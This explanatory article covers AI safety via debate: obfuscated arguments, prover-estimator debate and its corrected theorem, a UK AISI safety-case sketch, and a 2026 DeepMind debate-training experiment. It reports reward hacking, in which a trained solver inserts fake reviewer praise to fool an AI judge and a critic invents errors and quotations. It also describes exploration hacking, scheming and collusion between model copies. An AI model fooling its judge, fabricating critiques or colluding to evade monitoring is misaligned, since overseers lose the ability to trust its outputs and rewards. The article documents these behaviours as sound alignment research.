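An opponent normally helps a judge by finding a mistake. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can find the false step. The 2023 protocols avoid this problem by having Alice write out her whole argument, but they give up recursion, in which the debaters expand only the part in dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps recursion and has Bob, the opponent, estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true instead of finding the mistake. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

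### Debates about physics problems

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were unlikely to work out the answers themselves. Dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win, so the researchers repeatedly changed the rules. They made both sides list explicit claims because dishonest debaters were avoiding precise answers, and added cross-examination to stop them from using ambiguous words and choosing a meaning later.

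The researchers then encountered a tactic they could not stop. The dishonest debater gave a long argument in which every step looked plausible and only a few were wrong. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases, the judge hears one debater vouch for the argument and the other insist that it contains a mistake somewhere. Checking a single step rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because even in the obfuscated argument that step will almost certainly be right.

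The honest arguments were also long. In one example, about 30 steps covered less than half of the argument. Where the two sides disagreed most about a final step, one thought it was 96% likely to be true and the other nearly 100%.

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as anybody knows, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, and finding out which means finding out whether A is true. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one of them is wrong.

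### One false subclaim in a hundred

A question about prime numbers shows why this defeats ordinary debate. Suppose that x has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes that nobody has revealed. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but the test doesn't give them the factors, and no publicly known method finds those quickly on an ordinary computer.

Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that no number in it divides x. The smaller of the two secret primes is in one of the ranges, so exactly one of her 100 subclaims is false. She chooses the ranges so that, as far as anyone can tell, each is equally likely to contain that prime.

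In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to name the false subclaim. He can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right. Even if he is, Alice can divide that range into 100 smaller ones and make him guess again. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a million. Training rewards the winner, so Alice would learn that this lie almost always works.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is extremely hard, so Bob's failure to find one proves little. But they saw nothing in the arguments about physics that would similarly alert the judge.

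### How the new protocol works

In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice says whether his figure is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
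4. A random draw picks an answer to every subclaim according to Bob's probabilities, and the judge works out what those answers imply for the original claim. Over many debates, this tests whether Bob's new figures agree with his earlier one.
5. Alice picks the subclaim that she thinks Bob has most wrong, and says whether his figure for it is too high or too low.
6. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim. Once a subclaim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true.

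Alice is in effect betting against Bob's probabilities. Let p be the probability she bets on, and let v be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. She receives v − p if she said p was too low, p − v if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. Bob receives the opposite amount. The judge determines v in the final round, and the random draw determines it in earlier rounds.

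The final bet counts in full, and each earlier bet counts for 1/ρ as much as the next one. The protocol parameter ρ depends on how fragile the arguments are. Alice also receives a starting reward equal to the probability Bob gives to her original answer, multiplied by 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim.

### The same hundred subclaims

Suppose the debate about x splits the claim only once. Bob knows from the fast test that x is not prime, so he gives Alice's claim a probability of 0 and she gets no starting reward. He forecasts that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 99% chance of being true. Every random draw then contains one false subclaim, so Alice's argument always fails. This matches the probability of 0 that Bob gave her claim, so she gains nothing from the comparison.

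If Bob had given each of the 100 subclaims a separate 99% chance without saying how they depend on one another, all 100 would have come out true in about 37% of draws (0.99^100), and Alice could have collected a reward for the inconsistency. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had already introduced a rule that let debaters state probabilities that depend on other answers.

Alice still has to bet on one of the subclaims:

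| Alice's bet | If the subclaim is true (99% chance) | If it is false (1% chance) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% is too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| 99% is too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |

Whichever bet she makes, she earns nothing on average. If she had truthfully answered that x is not prime, Bob would have agreed and she would have kept the full starting reward. Training therefore favours the truthful answer, even though nobody found the factor.

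This depends on Bob knowing as much as Alice. If Alice had made x herself by multiplying two primes, she would know which range contained the factor. She could pick that range, say that 99% was too high, and gain 0.99. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post explaining the paper, Irving said the two debaters should be the same or similar models and that Bob should have access to Alice's reasoning or context. He expected the protocol to fail if Alice was a much stronger or very different model.

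### What the theorems guarantee

The corrected paper proves two main results:

- Completeness: if Alice knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim, and her argument is stable, she can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to a/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here a is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power.

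If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob can therefore hold her to about 80% of the full honest reward.

The completeness proof relies on later bets being worth more. If Bob lies about the original question, he has to keep lying about the subclaims or contradict himself. The judge exposes the lie in the final round at the latest. Because the stakes have risen by then, what Alice wins makes up for what she lost earlier.

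For soundness, Bob only needs to give probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, so he doesn't have to know which subclaims are true. The proof starts with an uninformative forecast and corrects it whenever Alice could exploit a difference between the forecast and the truth. After a limited number of corrections, no exploitable difference is left. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and how much computation he needs at most.

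That limit grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each split, because it contains the factor 2^(3q), which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 100 subclaims. In the example, Bob needs far less computation because his forecast is so simple, but the general guarantee is practical only if Alice makes a handful of subclaims at a time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the expected result of training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy knowing that a follower will choose the best reply. Alice has to lead because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. If Alice lacks the necessary knowledge on at most 1% of questions and a stable argument on at most another 1%, then in every such equilibrium, up to a small tolerance, she answers fewer than 5% of questions incorrectly.

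To approach this equilibrium in practice, they recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. Alice's average reward should then show whether training has worked. If it is close to 1/ρ^(d+1) against a well-trained Bob, she must be answering almost every question correctly. If Bob is weak, a high reward may mean only that she has learned to beat him.

### When a true argument is too fragile

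An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims have only a limited effect on its conclusion. The corrected definition requires that if Bob's probability for every subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε.

The argument about ranges is fragile. Suppose x is prime and Alice truthfully says so, using the same 100 ranges. She knows that every subclaim is true, because x has no divisors in any of them. But Bob can dishonestly repeat his earlier forecast that exactly one subclaim is false. Each of his probabilities is wrong by only one percentage point, but together they reduce the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 0%. This argument therefore needs a ρ of 100.

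If the designer has set ρ to 2, an honest Alice should receive 1/2², or 0.25. Bob's lie deprives her of this reward. She can pick any subclaim and correctly say that 99% is too low, but that earns her only 0.01, so Bob gains 0.24 by lying. Setting ρ to 100 would remove his incentive to lie, but her guaranteed reward would fall to 1/100², or 0.0001. With three levels of splitting, it would be one part in 100 million, which is almost useless as a training signal.

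Brown-Cohen and Irving say that stability is necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety". The soundness proof doesn't assume stability, and in the first example a dishonest Alice earned nothing even though her argument was extremely fragile. Wrong answers cannot earn Alice a high average reward against a good enough Bob. She may still not learn to answer correctly when no stable argument exists, but the developers would see her low score and know not to rely on her.

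Alice can make an argument more stable by giving several independent reasons for its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who submits a large software change. A reviewer may not be able to find a bug by reading the code but can ask for tests. No single test has to be conclusive if many different tests together make it likely that the code works. If the conclusion requires only that more than half of 100 pieces of evidence hold up, a ρ of 2 is enough. With three levels of splitting, the honest reward is then 1/16.

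Voting this way brings back a safety problem. If 60 of the tests share a wrong assumption, they can all pass even when the code is broken, and the majority will be wrong. The protocol does not check whether pieces of evidence are independent. The judge has to establish that some other way, and the 2025 paper leaves open how to do so in general.

### What the 2026 version corrects

The 2025 paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance Bob gives a subclaim once the answers to the earlier subclaims are known. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the overall chance that a subclaim is true, averaged over all possible answers to the others. Three new co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error.

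In the majority-vote example, suppose that all 100 pieces of evidence are sound, but Bob says that each has a 10% chance of being false. If he treats them as independent, he expects about ten to be false, and the chance that 50 or more are false is negligible. The argument was therefore extremely stable under the old definition.

But Bob can instead forecast a 20% chance that a randomly chosen half of the evidence is false and an 80% chance that all of it is true. Each piece still has a 10% chance of being false overall, but the majority now fails 20% of the time. The old definition did not cover this forecast because its conditional probabilities are far from the truth. If one piece is false, for example, the chance that any other piece is false rises to about 50%. But Alice's guaranteed profit comes from Bob's overall probability that a single piece is false, which is off by only ten percentage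 points. The old condition therefore could not guarantee an honest Alice her reward.

Completeness and the equilibrium result still hold with the corrected definition, and soundness is unaffected because it does not depend on stability. But the new condition is harder to meet. The main 2025 theorem required errors to shrink by half from the subclaims to the conclusion, and no argument can do that under the corrected definition. If some combination of false subclaims would defeat the conclusion, Bob can give that combination a probability of ε. No subclaim is then off by more than ε, but the conclusion is off by the full ε. So ρ can never be less than 1 for an argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. A 2025 theorem that derived the old kind of stability from independent evidence therefore cannot hold unchanged under the new definition.

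The corrected paper shows that the smallest ρ an argument allows equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity mathematicians already use to study yes-or-no functions. To calculate it, one assigns weights to the combinations of changed answers that would reverse the conclusion. The weights of all the combinations that include a given subclaim must add up to no more than 1, and the sensitivity is the largest total weight possible. If all 100 subclaims have to be true, each can carry a weight of 1 by itself, for a total of 100. If the conclusion fails only when at least 50 are false, every combination includes at least 50 subclaims, so the total is at most 2.

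The protocol could still be much more efficient than ordinary recursive debate. A majority vote among five subclaims has a ρ of 5/3. Nine levels of splitting would produce almost two million final subclaims, and an honest Alice would earn at least 0.006 on average. If Bob had to guess which one of those subclaims was flawed, he would succeed about once in two million debates.

### Whether this solves the original problem

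Beth Barnes praised the technical work in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In 2020, she and Christiano had wanted to distinguish long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then it ignores the long honest ones too. Barnes wrote that prover-estimator debate did not solve the examples in the original post, and that its stability condition excluded proofs in which every step has to be correct. She was commenting on the 2025 definition, and the corrected one allows such proofs in principle, but with a reward so small that the protocol has no real advantage over guessing.

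She saw two ways forward. Most of what debaters know might turn out to have short, stable arguments, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Otherwise, researchers would need a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if one existed. For example, a mathematician can often quickly see that a proposed lemma is false, but has no similar intuition about which range contains a factor of a number.

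Irving agreed with this assessment. A year later he told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thought any scalable oversight method might run into it when AI systems become superhuman.

Errors that people share remain a problem, as they were for the 2023 protocols. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving called this a big issue and said it might be possible to find protocols that withstand some kinds of systematic error.

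There is little experimental evidence so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) reported what they called the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. They used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on stories from the QuALITY reading test. More capable models decided whether the final subclaims were true. Bob learned from the correct labels for the subclaims, and Alice learned from her rewards.

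Neither improved reliably. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with a larger model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% even though he could read the story. Guan and Hou argue that the incentives in the theory may not produce behaviour that models can learn, but they don't regard their result as a refutation. The result provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, which they did not test. Models that cannot split a claim into relevant parts are also too weak to show how the protocol would work with capable debaters.

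### What a safety case would still need

Irving continued this work through two changes of employer. After leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, he joined the UK AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) and became its chief scientist. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he still considered technical safety research critically important but thought coordination needed more resources. In 2026 he left for family reasons and co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that launched that June as Sequent. It combines theory with experiments and invests heavily in automating both. The July 2026 version of the paper lists him at Resolution but notes that he did the work at the institute. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were at Google DeepMind, so DeepMind's theoretical work on debate had become a collaboration with outside researchers.

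While Irving was at the institute, he and colleagues also examined what debate would contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published in May 2025, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a report, and the company resets the data centre. The developer would have to establish four claims:

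1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
3. The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

An accurate reward mainly supports the second claim, and only if the problem of obfuscated arguments is solved and human judgements are reliable enough. The theorems for prover-estimator debate also support part of the first claim by showing that suitable strategies exist, but they do not show that training will find them.

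One reason it might not is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids high-reward strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. UK AISI suggested keeping Alice fixed while training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but UK AISI knew of no method to reliably rule it out.

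The company would support the third claim by continuing to train the agent, while it is in use, through debates about its answers and actions. This would not prevent individual mistakes, so the fourth claim requires a setting where a few mistakes cannot do much damage. The sketch therefore keeps the agent offline and excludes questions that depend on value judgements. A company that gave the same agent control of critical infrastructure could not use this argument, even if the debate rewards were perfect.

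UK AISI did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from the sketch. The evidence that training can reach the equilibrium was especially weak. Fast methods exist for solving leader-follower games when a table can list every possible strategy, but no table could list everything two language models might write in a debate.

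## DeepMind's 2026 debate-training experiment

Debate theory concerns models trained to win, but in DeepMind's 2024 experiment the researchers only prompted existing models to argue. In August 2026 DeepMind's amplified oversight team published a training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward that human raters supply in RLHF. The team trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge and its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy rose slightly higher and stayed there. But the researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because otherwise it fooled the judge instead.

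### Why the judge is an AI

In a post with the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team explained why it used an AI judge. Many recent advances in AI come from training on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The team calls tasks without such a check "fuzzy", and thinks nearly every task is at least partly fuzzy. Code should also be easy to maintain, for example, and an agent should not pass the tests by subverting what the user wanted. Good writing and open-ended research are entirely fuzzy.

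People could judge some of this work, but not fast enough. A single attempt at a task by an AI agent can be millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading. The team therefore expects each generation of AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the protocol, but would not judge the outputs directly.

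This gives people a smaller role than in the 2018 proposal, where the judge learned from human verdicts. In 2024 the DeepMind team still planned to make its AI judges decide more like people, but the 2026 experiment used an unmodified, publicly available model. This matters little for mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on opinion. On questions of values, though, debate would train a model to satisfy whatever standards the judge had, and the audits would have to reveal any difference between those standards and what people want.

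The team's main safety argument is that debate could keep a faulty reward from teaching models bad habits. Suppose a coding agent discovers that it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If this earns a high reward often enough, the agent may become generally disposed to act as if the ends justify the means. The team hopes that a critic would expose the edited tests and so prevent the habit from forming. It considers this more important than using debate to train models on special datasets about honesty or scheming.

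The team suspects that a better judge would not be enough, because strong optimisation against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually expose its weaknesses unless something in the training counteracts this. In every set-up the researchers tried, a model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge. They tested only one judge model, at two levels of ability, so the general claim remains a hypothesis.

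### One model in two roles

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers used half of them for training and held out the other half to measure progress. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

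Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the training run.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
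4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of the eight votes in her favour. Bob's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Averaging the votes smooths out some of the judge's inconsistency. Bob also loses reward for exceeding the word limit.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, and each batch of training examples improves it in both roles. For each problem, the software picks one turn at random and generates the debate up to that turn once. It then generates several versions of the turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. The versions share the same history, so their rewards indicate which one works best.

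The researchers had the correct answers but did not use them in debate training. They wanted to imitate a fuzzy task, where no answer key exists, and still measure what went wrong. They compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, her reward came from the judge, with no critic involved. In the other, it came from the answer key.

As in the 2018 proposal, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so debate adds no computation when the finished model is used. For the same reason, the team allows Bob to lie, provided that Alice learns to give correct answers. It compares him to a highly motivated lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts.

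### Telling progress from persuasion

In a fuzzy task, a developer can see the reward but not the accuracy. The reward rises when Alice solves more problems, and it also rises when she gets better at fooling the judge. To distinguish the two, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the answer key and calculated the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from four counts:

- TP, right answers that the judge accepts
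- TN, wrong answers that the judge rejects
- FP, wrong answers that the judge accepts
- FN, right answers that the judge rejects

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The result is 1 if every verdict is correct, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The made-up figures below show how the result can fall while the reward rises. In both rows, Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

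| Stage of training | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Alice's mathematics has not improved, but her reward has risen by more than a third because the judge now accepts most of her wrong answers. The paper therefore measures reward hacking by the fall in MCC. The judge's accuracy would be a poorer measure, for the same reason that Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1. The MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct answers, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

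A falling MCC can be a sign of hacking, but it can also occur because the model has improved and its remaining mistakes are harder to notice. The evidence for hacking is much stronger when the model's accuracy also falls, as it did here without a critic.

### Two points higher, and steadier

The table shows the highest accuracy Alice reached on the held-out problems.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
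|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training on the answer key gives a rough ceiling for what a judge's reward could achieve. Using the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage sounds large because the gap is small; debate helped Alice solve about two more problems in every hundred. The ceiling also comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same gain would be about 65% of the gap.

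The comparison uses three runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. Their calculation treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, although a problem's difficulty affects all of them. The four debate runs had different word limits or instructions and reached similar peaks, so the result does not seem to depend on one favorable setting.

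The researchers care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy declined and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, the MCC held up much longer and her accuracy levelled off instead of dropping. On mathematics problems, a developer could avoid the decline by checking the answer key and stopping training in time. On a fuzzy task, nobody would know when the peak had passed, because they could see only the reward, which would still be rising. A method that stays near its peak is much more useful for such tasks than one that reaches a similar peak but soon collapses.

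Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, by three quarters. Also, only about half of each batch taught Alice to write solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even if Bob contributed nothing. But Alice's accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so she was not just at an earlier stage of the same rise and fall. She also did not pick up the most blatant tricks that she learned without a critic.

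Both players can keep improving while their win rate in self-play stays steady, so the researchers checked whether learning had stopped by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, after which neither made consistent progress. The researchers also found no clear cycling, in which each player keeps returning to old strategies to beat the other's new ones. This is some evidence that training settled down, which a safety case based on debate would need to show. But the versions they compared were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed slower cycles.

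### How Alice fooled the judge

When trained without a real critic, Alice began adding made-up commentary from Bob or the judge to the solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the solver has to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters in the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive after letter 8 and go straight to the top, so she counted only the possible sets of remaining letters among the first seven and got 2⁷, or 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possibilities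 instead of one, and summing over every possible set of those letters gives 704.

Alice followed her solution with imaginary reviews, writing "Bob can't find flaws" and predicting an "Easy win". The judge was told to ignore persuasive language, but it repeated her steps approvingly and accepted the answer. During this training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice also learned to sound authoritative, take unjustified shortcuts and declare a problem flawed.

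Learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. When Alice's reward came from the answer key, she did much better on the training problems than on the held-out ones, but this gap was much smaller when the reward came from the judge. Training on only a fifth of the problems widened the gap a lot with the answer key and a little with the judge, and it made reward hacking start sooner. The researchers attribute this to the fact that each kind of problem needs its own mathematics, while confident language sways a judge in the same way on all of them. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could teach a model a trick it then uses on all the others.

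With a real opponent, Alice no longer showed most of these behaviours, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob's better critiques were short and specific. In one debate, Alice had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. She worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it, which gave her about 15.86 instead of the true minimum of about 15.97. Bob pointed out that an equation that needed three positive solutions has only one real solution at that value. The judge confirmed this and ruled against Alice.

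In his weaker critiques, Bob complained about the wording of a problem, for example that it didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won him a vote or two but seldom a majority. When he accused Alice of contradicting herself in a correct solution to a problem about a geometric sequence, the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

In most runs, Bob's instructions described him as an "Honest Broker" whose duty was to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he hardly ever conceded, because every vote for Alice reduced his reward. In another run, the researchers told him to present the strongest case against her, and he ended up behaving the same way.

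### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Debate is meant for judges who cannot solve the problem alone. To get closer to that situation, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They also tested a longer debate in which Alice could answer Bob's critique before the verdict.

Alice exploited this weakened judge soonest when there was no critic. Adding Bob slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and adding Alice's rebuttal slowed it further. Alice's accuracy was lowest with no critic, higher with Bob, and highest with the rebuttal, when it nearly matched her accuracy in the ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. The rebuttal had given no advantage with the full-strength judge, whose performance was already holding up.

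In one of these debates, Alice correctly solved a problem about two numbers for which xʸ = yˣ. Bob found no mistake, so he urged the judge to look carefully at a derivative she had calculated. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and explained how she had used it. The judge accepted her answer. Without her reply, a judge with no room to check the derivative might have taken Bob's vague warning as a sign of a real error.

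This is better evidence for including replies than DeepMind's 2024 experiment, in which extra rounds made no significant difference. However, against the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice answered in capital letters and accused him of misconduct. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, and the researchers called the result a tentative point in favour of longer debates.

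The judge was also weak in an unusual way, because it had the same knowledge as before but little opportunity to use it. A person judging a superhuman system may have plenty of time but lack the concepts needed to follow the argument. The experiment does not show whether a rebuttal would help in that case.

### Debaters told to mislead

The researchers also tested whether training could overcome an instruction to deceive. They told Alice to solve each problem correctly in private, then plant one subtle error that led to a wrong final answer. At first her accuracy was very low, and she sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. Her peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions, presumably because getting the right answer was an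 easier way to win than defending a wrong one.

This also happened without a critic, so debate does not fully explain it. A judge that can usually recognise a correct solution already rewards Alice for producing one. As in the main experiment, debate led to a higher peak and kept the judge reliable for longer.

In a harsher version with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. They told Bob to attack Alice's solution if it was right and defend it if it was wrong. He invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often believed him, which lowered the judge's MCC. Alice's accuracy still rose to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. This fits the team's view that Bob does not have to be honest, at least when his lies do not overwhelm the signal Alice receives.

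An instruction to mislead is much easier to remove than a goal that a model has learned. The model had no goal of its own that favored wrong answers, and it got more reward by ignoring the instruction. A scheming model might instead solve every training problem correctly to keep its goal. The researchers describe their test as relatively mild and leave learned misalignment for later work.

### Simpler remedies that failed

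Debate is more complicated than ordinary training, so the researchers also looked for simpler ways to protect the judge. In one, the judge chose between two of Alice's solutions to the same problem. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make the faults in an incorrect one more obvious. Instead, Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than before, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness. RLHF normally relies on comparisons of this kind, as did the debate procedure that Shah had described.

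In another attempt, Alice had to divide its solution into short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then dropped quickly. The researchers suspect that following the format left less capacity for the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, debate worked no better than having no critic when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic was ready-made and did not learn. The researchers conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. A critic that does not learn keeps the same blind spots, and Alice could presumably learn to exploit them as she exploited the judge.

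These comparisons do not cover every simple alternative. For example, a developer who read the transcripts would quickly notice the imaginary reviews and could penalise them or delete them before the judge saw the solution. That would remove only one trick, but it would make a stronger baseline to compare debate against.

### Bob's advantage over the judge

The most serious problem appeared when the researchers did not limit Bob's critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the judge favored them for their length, and Bob soon won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If all eight votes go against her whatever she writes, right and wrong answers both earn 0, so she can't learn from the reward which answers are better.

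*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* states that, with current models and protocols, judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. This is a setback for the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, because a false refutation is also a lie. Against this judge, an unrestricted Bob could produce a false refutation more easily than Alice could write a solution that would survive. Wells and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment in the same year, also found that the critic misled the judge.

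Bob has an advantage because he moves second and can adapt his attack to what Alice wrote, while she has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. In its post, the team interprets this partly as a sign that debate is working as intended, because it forces Alice to be overwhelmingly convincing from the start. But the team also concedes that Bob's behaviour does not inspire confidence. Even with a word limit, he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw.

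A 150-word limit kept this under control but made some honest critiques impossible. Explaining a subtle mistake in a long proof may take several paragraphs. The limit would be a bigger problem in the tasks the team most wants to supervise, such as reviewing months of research or a large body of code. The researchers would prefer a protocol or a stronger judge that could handle longer arguments, but they have not found one.

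It is also unclear how a developer would choose the word limit for a fuzzy task. The researchers could see from the answer key that accuracy had collapsed. Without one, a developer would still notice a critic that won every debate. A critic that won 40% of debates, half of them unfairly, would be much harder to detect, because nobody would know how many it should have won. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results, which is reassuring, but only for these models and problems.

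### Why accuracy levelled off

Even at its best, debate closed less than half of the gap to the answer key, and the researchers do not know why. One possible reason is that Bob cannot convey what he knows to the judge. To investigate this, they kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to decide whether her answer was right reasonably well when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

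So the model can learn to recognise mistakes but still struggle to convince the judge of them. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent to teach Bob which arguments work, or too resistant to persuasion. One transcript shows how erratic the judge could be. Alice, instructed to give a wrong answer, had offered 1,024 when the correct answer was 4,096. The judge calculated the eighth root of 1,024 as 1.78, when it is about 2.38, and called 1,024 the known answer, yet still ruled against her. Training on verdicts like this gives Bob little guidance about which of his points mattered.

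The task may also have made debate less useful than it is in theory. In the 2023 protocols, Bob wins by pointing to one false step. In this experiment, the judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a false step can still end in the right answer. When Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might therefore have had to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Having the judge assess the reasoning as well as the answer would be closer to the theory, but those verdicts could not be checked against an answer key.

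Mathematics also makes the judge's job easier because the judge can check an equation and find that Bob is bluffing. If the players were arguing about whether an essay was well written or a research plan was promising, a confident but empty argument would be much harder to dismiss. The team therefore prioritizes testing debate on fuzzy tasks like these. It suggests using smaller models as the players and the judge, and replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. The results would be only as trustworthy as the more powerful model.

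### Debaters who must not collude

The reward is accurate only if both players try as hard as they can to win. Opposed rewards encourage this, but two copies of a misaligned model might still protect each other, as they might when one monitors the other in deployment.

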